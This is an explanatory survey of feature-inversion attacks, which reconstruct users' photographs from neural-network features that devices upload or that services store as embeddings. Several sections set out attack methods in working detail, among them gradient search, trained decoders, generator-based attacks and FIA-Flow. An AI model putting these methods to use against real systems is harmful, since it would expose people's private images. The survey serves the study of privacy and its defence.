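# Reconstructing raw inputs from neural-network features, and what it means for uploading features to the cloud

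## How features come to be uploaded and who could invert them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through a long sequence of arithmetic steps. In many designs, a phone, camera or sensor runs only the first steps and uploads the intermediate numbers, called features, to a server that runs the rest. The photograph itself never leaves the device, and designers have often treated this as a privacy safeguard. Feature inversion is an attempt to get around that safeguard by reconstructing a particular user's photograph, recording or text from the features alone.

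### One photograph inside a classifier

ResNet, the image classifier that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, illustrates what features are. It takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 150,528 numbers. It returns 1,000 scores, one for each category of object it can recognise.

Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. ResNet's first layer slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across the photograph, two pixels at a time. At each stop it multiplies the 147 colour values in the window by 147 fixed weights and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge running from dark to light. The layer does this with 64 different sets of weights, which gives 64 numbers at each of 112 by 112 positions.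 Training sets the weights through repeated small adjustments on 1.28 million labelled photographs.

The outputs of this layer and every later layer, except the final scores, are features. Deeper layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones on an increasingly coarse grid. In the 18-layer version of ResNet, the numbers are as follows.

| Point in the network | Grid | Numbers per position | Total | Compared with the photograph |
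|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 | 1 |
| After the first layer | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 | 5.3 times |
| After the first group of layers | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 | 1.3 times |
| After the second group | 28 × 28 | 128 | 100,352 | two thirds |
| After the third group | 14 × 14 | 256 | 50,176 | one third |
| After the fourth group | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 | one sixth |
| After averaging over the grid | 1 × 1 | 512 | 512 | 0.3 per cent |

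The 512 numbers in the last row form an embedding, a fixed-length vector that summarises a whole input. Photographs with similar content tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so embeddings are useful for search. In the first row, there are five times as many features as values in the photograph, so the number of features gives no reason to think the picture has been lost.

### Why devices upload features

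Uploading features began as a way to save time and battery. In *Neurosurgeon*, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) found that a cloud graphics processor could classify a 152-kilobyte photograph in 6 milliseconds, but uploading the photograph took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and more than 870 over 3G. The mobile device's graphics processor took 81 milliseconds to classify it, and its ordinary processor took 382. The Neurosurgeon software therefore looked for the best layer at which to split the network between device and cloud, given the state of the connection and the load on the server. Phones and networks have since changed, but small connected devices still face tight limits on computation, memory, battery and bandwidth, as Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026) describe in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT*.

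Engineers call this arrangement split inference, or collaborative inference. The device runs the part of the network before the cut, the encoder, and the server runs the rest. An early cut leaves the device less to compute, but the features can take up more data than the original photograph. In most relevant applications, the features become smaller than the input only in later layers, according to *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia, 2021), so cutting late enough to shrink the data leaves most of the computing to the device. Many designs therefore compress the features before sending them.

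MPEG, the body behind widely used video formats, is preparing a standard for such compression, called Feature Coding for Machines. It had reached the Draft International Standard stage by MPEG's Hangzhou meeting in late 2026, according to SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*, which mentions drones that inspect wind turbines as a proposed use. *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision* (Eimon, Merlos and colleagues, 2025) also lists shop and street cameras, connected cars and augmented-reality glasses.

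Privacy is the third reason for uploading features, and the least examined. Eimon and colleagues credit split inference with "strong privacy" because the device sends features instead of video. Matsubara and colleagues are more careful, saying only that features compressed for one task may lack the information needed to reconstruct the full input. The privacy argument depends on that possibility, but Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, object that features are not private by construction.

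Search systems also store features in the cloud. A company passes each of its documents or photographs through an encoder and stores the resulting embeddings in a database. The encoder also turns each user's query into an embedding, and the database returns the entries nearest to it. Face recognition can work the same way, with one stored embedding per enrolled person. A split-inference server needs features only while it computes an answer, but a database has to keep its embeddings for as long as anyone wants to search it, so a single theft can expose years of material.

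### Who could invert them

Both arrangements fit one line of notation:

z = f(x)

Here x is the user's input, f is the encoder, and z is what the device or the company sends. The attacker holds z and wants to estimate x. This set-up has many names in the literature. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) calls it "instance encoding" and lists as variants data obfuscation, learnable encryption, split learning and split inference.

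Three kinds of people could obtain z. The server's operator receives it as part of running the service. Security researchers call an operator "honest but curious" if it runs the agreed computation faithfully but also studies the data it receives; *FedPix* (2026) says such an operator "only observes uploaded intermediate representations". An eavesdropper could intercept z on the network, and a thief could copy stored embeddings in bulk from a database. Ordinary encryption of the connection stops the eavesdropper but not the operator or the thief, because the server decrypts the features on arrival.

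What an attacker can do with z depends on what else the attacker has. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights of f. It is realistic to assume that the operator of a split-inference service knows both. Matsubara and colleagues explain that in the simplest designs, the device runs the first layers of an unmodified network and the server runs the rest. Whoever supplied the network therefore has both halves. A black-box attacker can only feed inputs to the encoder and see the features it outputs. Either attacker may also have auxiliary data, which are inputs that resemble the victim's, such as a public collection of faces.

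With the weights but no auxiliary data, the attacker can search for an input that would have produced the observed features. Hoefler and colleagues write the search as a minimisation over candidate images x′:

minimise ℓ(f(x′), z) + λΩ(x′)

The attacker starts from an arbitrary image x′, runs it through the encoder, and measures the mismatch ℓ between the result and z. Using the weights of f, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the mismatch, adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat the cycle thousands of times. The term Ω penalises images that look unlike photographs, such as those with large jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

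An attacker with auxiliary data can invert features without knowing the encoder's weights. The attacker feeds each auxiliary image to the encoder and records the features, collecting thousands of feature-image pairs. The attacker then trains a second neural network, the decoder, on these pairs to map features back to images. Once trained, the decoder needs only a single pass to reconstruct an image from each stolen z.

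Both methods rely on a prior, the attacker's advance knowledge of what plausible inputs look like. The search encodes it in the penalty Ω, and the decoder learns it from the auxiliary images. In their mathematical analysis, Hwang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows f and the exact distribution of inputs, and who can exploit both without limit. No real attacker is this capable, but any bound on what this attacker can reconstruct also applies to every weaker one.

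Feature inversion is usually called a "model inversion attack", but the same term also covers attacks that recover a network's training data. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) defines the term as the recovery of training data, or of sensitive characteristics that the model represents, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it for the decoding of intermediate embeddings too. The two kinds of attack threaten different people. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on old X-rays and then offers it as a cloud service. An attack on training data starts from the finished model and threatens the patients whose X-rays were used to train it. Feature inversion starts from the z of a patient whose X-ray a clinic submits this morning, and it threatens that patient even if the classifier has retained nothing about anyone.

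### What processing can and cannot remove

A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets the terms for everything that follows. Suppose a device computes z from x, and somebody then computes w from z alone. Write I(x; z) for the mutual information between x and z, the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about x. Then

I(x; w) ≤ I(x; z)

No computation on the features z can add information about the photograph x, so a deeper layer never contains more information about it than a shallower one. The same limit applies to the attacker, and any detail in a reconstruction that z does not determine comes from the prior and may be wrong.

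However, the formula also allows equality, and that case matters just as much. Processing preserves all the information whenever f is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same features. More generally, *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2020) states that a network preserves all the detail of its input if and only if it is invertible.

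Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed that a good classifier can keep all the information in its input, such as the wallpaper behind a dog, until its last step. Each layer of their network, *i-RevNet*, splits its input numbers into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F can be any computation, even an irreversible one. To reverse the layer, one computes F(b) again from b and subtracts it from the other half to get a. An ordinary network shrinks its grid by discarding numbers, but i-RevNet moves them into extra values at each position. It misclassified 24.7 per cent of test photographs, the same share as a standard 50-layer ResNet, but needed about seven times as many weights. A version close to the ResNet's size misclassified 26.7 per cent.

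This shows that such a network can exist, using one built for the purpose. Ordinary classifiers do lose information, for instance where a layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring numbers. But a classifier can be accurate without losing information, so good performance on the task is no evidence that the input can't be recovered. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves a stronger result for language models, that they are injective (different inputs give different features).

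Injectivity guarantees that only one x fits a given z, but it doesn't provide a method for finding that x. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that their network's inverse was badly conditioned. Some large changes to the picture barely alter the features, so a little noise in z could hide them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore separates invertibility in the strict mathematical sense from invertibility on the inputs that actually occur, and adopts the practical test of whether anyone can find a working inverse.

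Conversely, an encoder that is not injective may protect very little. Deleting every second pixel of a photograph destroys information, but anyone can fill in the missing pixels from their neighbours. Hwang and colleagues formalise this idea with bounds in which reconstruction becomes harder when the encoder discards more directions of variation in the input, and when those directions are hard to guess from the prior.

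A transformation can therefore protect x only by destroying information about it, using a secret the attacker lacks, or making recovery require too many resources.

Destroying information is the only one of these that holds against an attacker with every key and unlimited computing power. But it reduces utility, the server's ability to do its task with what it receives. A server that has to recognise a face needs features that distinguish it from others, so the person's identity, the most sensitive fact about the photograph, has to survive. Disguising the features with a secret, most strictly by encryption, avoids that loss if the secret stays secret and the server can still do something useful with the disguised numbers. Relying on inversion to require too much computation is the least reliable approach unless a proof or a well-studied hard problem supports it. Most designers have argued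 for it by running a few existing attacks and reporting that they fail. Hwang and colleagues call reliance on such tests unsound, since a scheme can withstand every attack of its day and fall to a later one, as several already have.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

The simplest score for images is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Researchers usually convert it into the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *LightSplit* (2026) defines as −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error for pixel values between 0 and 1. A typical error of a tenth of the brightness range gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, and an error of a hundredth gives 40. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares luminance, contrast and structure, and ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. LPIPS is the distance between the two images' features in a neural network,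 so lower values mean a closer match.

Researchers can compute all of these scores in an experiment because they have the original image. An attacker, who doesn't have it, must judge a reconstruction by eye or by whether it proves useful. The scores also depend on the content of the images. When most of an image is plain black background, a failed reconstruction can still match most of the pixels, so *LightSplit* adds versions of the scores that count only the foreground.

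A common measure for text is word recall, the share of the original's words that appear in the reconstruction. It doesn't account for word order or for added words that weren't in the original, and it gives a surname or a diagnosis the same weight as "the".

For faces, the question is usually who the person is. A re-identification test compares the reconstruction with a gallery of known people and ranks them by resemblance. The rank-1 rate is how often the right person comes first, and the rank-5 rate is how often they are in the first five. Chance performance depends on the size of the gallery. The gallery photographs should be different from the ones under attack, as in Hoefler and colleagues' work, because otherwise the test may reward matching a picture instead of a person. *DiffMI* (2025) also distinguishes matching the target image from matching other images of the same person, and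 treats the latter as the main measure of leakage.

A reconstruction's pixel score may not show whether the person can be recognized. If the right face appears a few pixels too far to the left, the PSNR drops because nearly every pixel is mismatched, but any acquaintance would still recognize the person. A smooth, average-looking face in the right place may score well without identifying anyone. An attacker might also generate a new portrait of the same person, in a different pose and light, without recovering the original photograph. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) raises this possibility against face-recognition systems whose designers tested only pixel reconstruction.

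Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, measured how closely the usual scores match human judgements of privacy leakage. They attacked 14 classifiers, asked five people per image whether they could recognise what the reconstruction showed, and used the answers to rank the classifiers by how much they leaked. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the match with the human ranking was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. The reconstructions came from data exchanged during training, not from uploaded features, but the scores work the same way on both. An earlier study, *Privacy Partitioning* (2018), had called SSIM highly consistent with human perception, based on tests of image quality. The two findings are compatible, since a picture can look terrible and still show plainly who is in it. A low SSIM is therefore weak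 evidence that a face is safe, and Hoefler and colleagues report visual similarity and re-identification as separate results.

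## The first attacks on a split image classifier

Researchers first tried to turn neural-network features back into pictures because they had little idea what image classifiers retained of an image. They used two basic methods, a search and a trained decoder. In 2019, security researchers turned both methods into attacks by applying them to the features that a device sends to a server.

### Searching for a matching image

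In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) reconstructed photographs from every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, an influential early classifier. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which slide small windows of weights across a grid as ResNet's first layer does. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category.

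Their method is the search described earlier. It starts from random noise and measures the mismatch as the squared distance between f(x′) and z. Repeatedly adjusting the pixels in small steps, as this search does, is called gradient descent.

The penalty on implausible images has two parts. One grows steeply when pixel values leave their normal range. The other, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

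TV(x) = Σ [(x at the next column − x)² + (x at the next row − x)²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels. With β = 1, the penalty allows sharp edges but left isolated bright spikes in some reconstructions. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were photographically faithful, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers contained rearranged parts of the original. For example, a photograph of one flamingo produced several flamingos in different positions and sizes. The features of these reconstructions still matched the target well. At the last layer, the average mismatch was only 8.5 per cent of the typical distance between the features of two different photographs.

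Images with closely matching features can therefore look different. From the 1,000 scores of a single photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five visibly different images for which the network gave practically the same scores. When they weakened the penalty considerably, the features still matched, but the images barely resembled photographs.

### Two pixels by hand

An encoder small enough to invert by hand shows where this ambiguity comes from. Suppose a photograph has two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and x = (0.6, 0.2). The encoder computes three weighted sums and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU that most classifiers use:

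z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + 2x₂)

The sums are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, so the device sends z = (0.8, 0.4, 0).

An attacker who knows the weights can write two equations from the positive outputs, x₁ + x₂ = 0.8 and x₁ − x₂ = 0.4. Adding them gives 2x₁ = 1.2, so x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, which recovers the photograph exactly.

Gradient descent reaches the same answer without algebra. The first guess is plain grey, (0.5, 0.5). Its features are (1, 0, 0.5), and the squared mismatch with z is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.45. One step of size 0.1 moves the guess to (0.56, 0.26) and reduces the squared mismatch to about 0.01. (This takes the slope of ReLU at exactly zero to be zero, as most software does.) Each later step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, and after ten more steps both pixels are within 0.001 of their true values.

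Without the second output, the attacker has only 0.8 and 0. Every point on the line from (0, 0.8) to (0.8, 0) satisfies the equation x₁ + x₂ = 0.8, but the zero also means that −x₁ + 2x₂ was not positive. Substituting x₂ = 0.8 − x₁ gives 1.6 − 3x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ must be at least 0.533, which rules out two thirds of the line.

The remaining candidates all fit the features equally well, so the result depends on the prior. A search with a small total-variation penalty returns the smoothest candidate, (0.533, 0.267). Without the zero output, it would have returned (0.4, 0.4), a flat grey. Both answers are wrong, but each perfectly fits the outputs used to find it, so the attacker can't detect the error from those outputs. If the attacker knew that the first pixel in such photographs is always three times as bright as the second, the single output 0.8 would be enough to recover the correct input,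 (0.6, 0.2), exactly.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, learned the prior from photographs instead of specifying it by hand as a penalty. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, reducing the squared error between the reconstructed and original pixels.

Squared error has a known best answer, which is the average of all the images that could have produced the features, weighted by how likely each one is:

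g(z) = E[x | f(x) = z]

In the two-pixel example with the second output missing, if all the remaining candidates are equally likely, the ideal decoder returns their midpoint, (0.667, 0.133). In a photograph, the features may not determine exactly where each hair in a dog's coat lies, and the average over all the possibilities is a blur. The two researchers' follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), attributes the over-smoothing in their first decoders to this averaging.

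Even when their images were blurred, the decoders recovered information that the search had missed. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deepest layers had lost the original colours and positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and the rough layout even from the 1,000 final scores. When they recoloured a photograph of a red apple green or blue, the decoder returned the right colour each time. Most of the information was in the small scores for categories outside the top five. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that features are safe, because the features may contain information that the attack didn't recover.

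A decoder can also add detail that is absent from the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this on older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale versions of photographs. The decoder often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly because it had learned their usual colours. Elsewhere it left areas grey or coloured them wrongly. Dosovitskiy and Brox also found that in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, almost all the information about the picture lay in which features were zero, and the exact values of the others hardly mattered.

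The two methods also do most of their computation at different times. A search starts over for every image, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's took about 6 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor. A decoder needs most of its computation for training. Dosovitskiy and Brox went through their training photographs between 15 and 60 times, but each reconstruction then took about 5 milliseconds.

### The 2019 attack on collaborative inference

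*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later research on inversion shifted mainly from understanding networks to attacking them. He, Zhang and Lee (2019) made that shift for split inference in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*. Until then, most work on privacy in machine learning had concerned training data. He and colleagues expected a user's live input to be harder to recover, because a network's weights depend on its training data and not on later inputs. But in split inference the server also receives features computed from the live input.

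They assumed a trustworthy device and an honest-but-curious server, and attacked two small classifiers. One recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The other sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and has six convolutional and two fully connected layers. They split the digit network after its first or second convolutional layer, and the photograph network after its first, fourth or sixth.

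An attacker who knows the weights runs a search much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, with total variation at β = 1 and a plain grey starting image. Zecheng He and colleagues used 500 steps for shallow cuts and 5,000 smaller steps for deep cuts. They recommended a heavier total-variation penalty for deeper cuts, because the features then determine less of the picture and the reconstruction depends more on the prior.

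An attacker who can only query the encoder trains a decoder. Zecheng He and colleagues tried training it on three kinds of data: the classifier's own training images, other images from the same collection, and random noise.

An attacker who has neither the encoder's weights nor any way to query it must first build a substitute. The attacker connects a new, untrained encoder to the server's half of the network and trains that encoder on labelled images until the combination classifies them correctly. The attacker then runs the search on the substitute as if it were the real encoder. The substitute is trained only to classify correctly, so its features may differ from the real encoder's, and any difference distorts the reconstruction.

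The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions. Except in the row for random noise, the attackers with auxiliary data used images from the same collection but not the classifier's own training set.

| What the attacker has | Digits, cut after layer 1 | Digits, layer 2 | Photographs, layer 1 | Photographs, layer 4 | Photographs, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.997 | 0.600 | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
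| Queries and similar images | 0.995 | 0.805 | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries and random noise | 0.719 | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| No queries, but the encoder's architecture | 0.912 | 0.465 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Neither queries nor architecture | 0.695 | 0.323 | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

After one convolutional layer, an attacker could recover nearly perfect copies of the input images with the weights, or with queries and similar images. For the colour photographs, even a decoder trained on noise was enough. After four layers, the attacker needed either the weights or a supply of realistic images. The classifier's own training set then worked only slightly better than other images from the same collection, with an SSIM of 0.694 against 0.680.

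When the network was split after six layers, every attack in the table scored an SSIM below 0.3, the threshold under which He and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable. The decoder trained on the classifier's own images scored 0.312 at the same split, just above the threshold. The threshold is a rough guide at best, because SSIM only loosely tracks what people can recognise.

Auxiliary images don't have to show the same kind of object as the victim's. OpenMined, a non-profit community that builds privacy software, demonstrated this in its tutorial *Extracting Private Data from a Neural Network*. It split a digit classifier after the first layer, which turned 784 pixels into 500 features. It then trained a decoder on handwritten letters and used it to reconstruct digits, which weren't in the decoder's training data. Letters and digits are made of similar strokes, so a decoder that has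 learned to redraw strokes can reconstruct both.

He et al. concluded that an attacker with suitable images should prefer the decoder even when the weights are available. Their results support this at the second layer of the digit classifier and the sixth layer of the photograph classifier, but the two methods perform almost equally at the photograph classifier's fourth layer. The decoder's more reliable advantage is convenience, since the attacker doesn't have to tune the penalty for each cut.

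They also advised designers to keep at least one fully connected layer on the device. When they cut the digit network at each layer in turn, reconstructions deteriorated sharply at the first fully connected layer, which combines information from the whole image and usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. But they ran this test with their weakest attacker, who has to build a substitute encoder, and Dosovitskiy and Brox had already recovered colours and layout from the fully connected layers of a larger network. Following the advice also means computing all the convolutional layers on the device, and designers usually split a network to avoid that work.

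### Inverting deep networks one block at a time

The earlier attacks used tiny images and shallow networks. In *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021) inverted much deeper classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels, assuming an attacker who knows the weights but has no real images.

Dong and colleagues first made 10,000 synthetic training images. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages and variances recorded during training. These stored statistics summarise the features of the training photographs. The researchers started from random images and adjusted them until their features matched these statistics.

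They then divided the encoder into short blocks and trained a small network to undo each one, beginning with the block nearest the input. A single block is much easier to reverse than the whole encoder, but a slight error in undoing one block can grow as it passes through the others, so they retrained all the inverses together each time they added one. They also ran every reconstruction back through the encoder and penalised differences from the original image's features at every layer.

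On RepVGG-A0, a classifier with 22 convolutional blocks, Dong and colleagues' reconstructions had a PSNR of 18.8 decibels, compared with 10.9 for the search by He and colleagues. The search took 210 seconds to invert four images, while the chain of inverses took 0.015 seconds on the same type of processor. For comparison, Dong and colleagues also trained Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder on synthetic images. Its PSNR was only 9.1 decibels, so synthetic images alone don't explain the improvement. Replacing the synthetic images with 10,000 real photographs helped only slightly, lowering the perceptual distance LPIPS from 0.443 to 0.430.

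Dong and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures from features 42 convolutional layers deep in ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the classifier described earlier. A ResNet-50 trained without labels leaked more detail than the standard one. The team showed examples of the recovered pictures but did not test whether viewers could recognise them.

Splitting the network at a deeper layer also protected inputs less than designers might expect. In RepVGG-A0, reconstructions from the sixteenth block were about as good as those from the eighth. Quality fell sharply only in the last two layers, and reconstructions from the final layer showed only the predominant colour.

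Stronger attacks have since replaced all of these. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both 2019 methods with newer ones on an 18-layer ResNet trained on celebrity faces. At the shallowest of three cuts, the old search scored 24.1 decibels, the old decoder 25.1 and the paper's own attack 33.1. At the deepest cut, the scores were 14.1, 20.8 and 21.8, so the old decoder came much closer to the new attack than the search did. The new attack relies on a pretrained image generator, as do the attacks of Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, and of Perera and colleagues. Such a generator can supply realistic detail where a smoothness penalty leaves flat patches and an averaging decoder leaves a blur.

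## Recovering photographs with image generators

An image generator is a neural network trained on a large collection of photographs to produce new, realistic ones. Many generators are free to download, and since 2023 attackers have used them to supply the detail that deep features lack. The reconstructions look much better than those from older attacks, but it is harder to tell which parts come from the victim's photograph and which from the generator.

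### Searching among realistic faces

A generator G turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Changing the code might change a face's age or angle, but nearly every code yields something that looks like a photograph. The attacker can therefore search over codes w instead of pixels:

minimise ‖f(G(w)) − z‖² over w

This search uses the same mismatch as the older searches but has far fewer candidates, as when the attacker in the two-pixel example knew the ratio between the pixels. But if no code produces the victim's face, the search can at best return a near match.

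*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this search to split inference with an attack called GLASS. Its generator is StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real photographs. The attack targeted an 18-layer ResNet that classifies 64-by-64-pixel faces as attractive or not. The generator was trained on photographs of people who did not appear in the classifier's training data.

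GLASS first adjusts one code for the whole image. It then makes ten copies, one for each layer of the generator it controls, and adjusts them separately to match the face more closely. With the classifier cut after its third block, the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between the reconstruction and the original was 0.140, compared with 0.298 for the best earlier search. After the fifth block, GLASS still produced faces that closely resembled the originals, while the earlier searches recovered nothing useful. Deeper cuts remained difficult because the search could settle on a wrong face that no small adjustment would improve. A variant, GLASS++, uses a trained network to predict a good starting code from the features.

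Qiu and colleagues allowed faces that StyleGAN would not produce by itself. After finding the best code, they adjusted the numbers that pass between the generator's blocks, starting with the early blocks, which set the overall appearance, and ending with the late ones, which set fine detail. They limited how far these numbers could move because large changes produce unrealistic images. At their deepest cut, the full method scored a PSNR of 21.8 decibels, compared with 18.7 without the limit and 18.2 without the adjustments between blocks.

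These attacks depend on a generator that suits the victim's photographs. When Qiu and colleagues used a StyleGAN trained on a different collection of faces, the score at the deepest cut fell from 21.8 to 18.9 decibels. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, which vary much more than aligned faces, their attack reached only 14.0 decibels there.

### One generator for any photograph

Diffusion models can produce a much wider range of images. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, using a network that has learned to predict the noise added to photographs. A general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion can generate almost any scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the victim photographs.

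In *DIA* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model specifically for inversion. They needed only query access to the encoder, which they used to collect 40,000 pairs of features and images. The features guide the denoising network at every level, so their influence doesn't fade partway through. The target was a small photograph classifier like the one in the 2019 attacks. Reconstructions from features taken after four convolutional layers had an SSIM of 0.939, compared with 0.685 for the 2019 decoder. After six layers, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.435 to 0.504. Training on images from unrelated categories lowered the new scores only slightly, to 0.934 and 0.476.

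Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, used a pretrained latent diffusion model instead. Such a model removes noise from a compressed version of an image, called a latent, and a decoder then turns the latent into pixels. When they had the encoder's weights, Zhang and colleagues searched for starting noise that would produce an image with matching features. Their reconstructions from layer 36 of ResNet-50 scored 29.9 decibels, compared with 8.0 for a search over pixels and 18.3 for a search that used only the diffusion model's decoder. When they had query access and 4,096 training images, they trained a network to predict the starting noise and reached 23.9 decibels.

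At layer 48 their search scored only 5.2 decibels. When they gave the generator a short description of the background, such as "snow" or "blue sky", the score rose to 14.9. These descriptions came from the attacker's own knowledge, not from the features, and one that fitted the victim's photograph poorly made the reconstruction worse. Zhang and colleagues also jointly reconstructed four video frames taken half a second apart. Because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, this raised the PSNR by an average of 7.3 decibels, which would help someone attacking a camera that uploads a continuous stream.

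Lei and colleagues tested their attack, DRAG, on CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled photographs. Developers often use either one without modification, so an attacker can download the same weights. At each denoising step, DRAG estimates the finished picture, runs the estimate through the encoder and steers the next step to reduce the difference between the encoder's output and z. At the last layer of one version of CLIP, DRAG's LPIPS was 0.186, compared with 0.579 for GLASS.

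### How FIA-Flow works

DRAG and the white-box attack by Zhang and colleagues need the encoder's weights and a long search for every image. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements with an attack called FIA-Flow. The attacker submits 4,096 photographs, about 0.3 per cent of the training photographs in the ImageNet collection, to the encoder and records their features. After training on these pairs, FIA-Flow reconstructs each new image in a single pass.

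The method relies on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for most of its information about images. That model's compressor, Enc, turns a photograph x into a latent, u₁ = Enc(x), a coarse grid with four numbers at each position. Its decoder, Dec, turns a latent back into a picture. The attacker has u₁ for the training photographs but has to estimate the victim's u₁ from the features.

**Alignment.** A network A maps the features to an initial estimate of the latent:

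u₀ = A(z)

It is trained to reduce both the squared distance between u₀ and u₁ and the pixel differences between Dec(u₀) and the photograph. As in the older decoders, squared error pushes u₀ towards an average of all the latents that fit the features, so Dec(u₀) has roughly the right layout but is blurred.

**Correction.** Ren and colleagues then use flow matching, a method that trains a network to move points from one set of positions to another. They draw a straight path from each estimate to the true latent:

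u_t = (1 − t)u₀ + t u₁, for t from 0 to 1

The velocity along this path is constant and equals u₁ − u₀. A second network, v, learns to predict the velocity from u_t and t. It consists of Stable Diffusion's denoising network, whose weights stay fixed, and a small set of new trainable weights. During an attack, FIA-Flow covers the whole path in one step:

û = u₀ + v(u₀, 0)

**Drawing.** The decoder turns the corrected latent into the reconstruction, x′ = Dec(û).

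The supplement to *What Your Features Reveal* justifies the single step by showing that the error in û equals the error in the predicted velocity. It argues that this error will be small because u₀ is already close to u₁. This argument leaves out the case where several photographs fit the same features. Suppose one number in u₀ is 0.5, and the true value is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The correct velocity is then either −0.3 or +0.3. A network trained on squared error will predict the average, zero, so the step will leave the number at 0.5.

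Flow matching alone would therefore leave much of the blur. However, Ren and colleagues also train v to reduce the LPIPS and pixel differences between the finished picture and the original. LPIPS penalises blur heavily, so the network gets a lower loss by producing one sharp version, even if some details are wrong. This part of the training probably accounts for most of the sharpness of one-step reconstructions.

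### What FIA-Flow recovered

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used for training. They ran a ResNet-50 classifier on each reconstruction and counted how often it picked the original photograph's class out of 1,000 options. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 75 per cent of untouched photographs correctly, so that is roughly the highest score to expect from an attack.

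| Network and cut | PSNR (decibels) | Class recognised, alignment only | Class recognised, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first group of layers | 30.0 | 64.3% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50, second group | 29.7 | 63.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, third group | 26.3 | 32.0% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50, last block | 20.3 | 4.4% | 36.8% |
| Swin-B, early layer | 27.3 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 20.6 | 5.7% | 28.8% |
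| YOLO11n, module 8 | 20.9 | 4.1% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B, last block | 20.1 | 9.2% | 42.8% |

YOLO11n is an object detector. Swin-B and DINOv2-B are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information between them.

On ResNet-50's last block, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 13.6 decibels, and the classifier recognised none of its reconstructions. FIA-Flow scored 20.3 decibels there without a text hint. Layer 48, where Zhang and colleagues' search failed, is at almost the same depth, so the features there still contained a good deal about the photograph that their search had failed to extract.

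The attack also works with very little training data. The classifier recognised 27.7 per cent of reconstructions from the last block with 128 training pairs, 31.1 per cent with 256, and 27.7 per cent with 1,024. These differences could be due to chance, since the standard error on 1,000 test images is about 1.5 percentage points. The generator can already produce realistic photographs, so the pairs are needed only for learning how features correspond to latents. A limit on queries would have to be very strict to prevent the attack.

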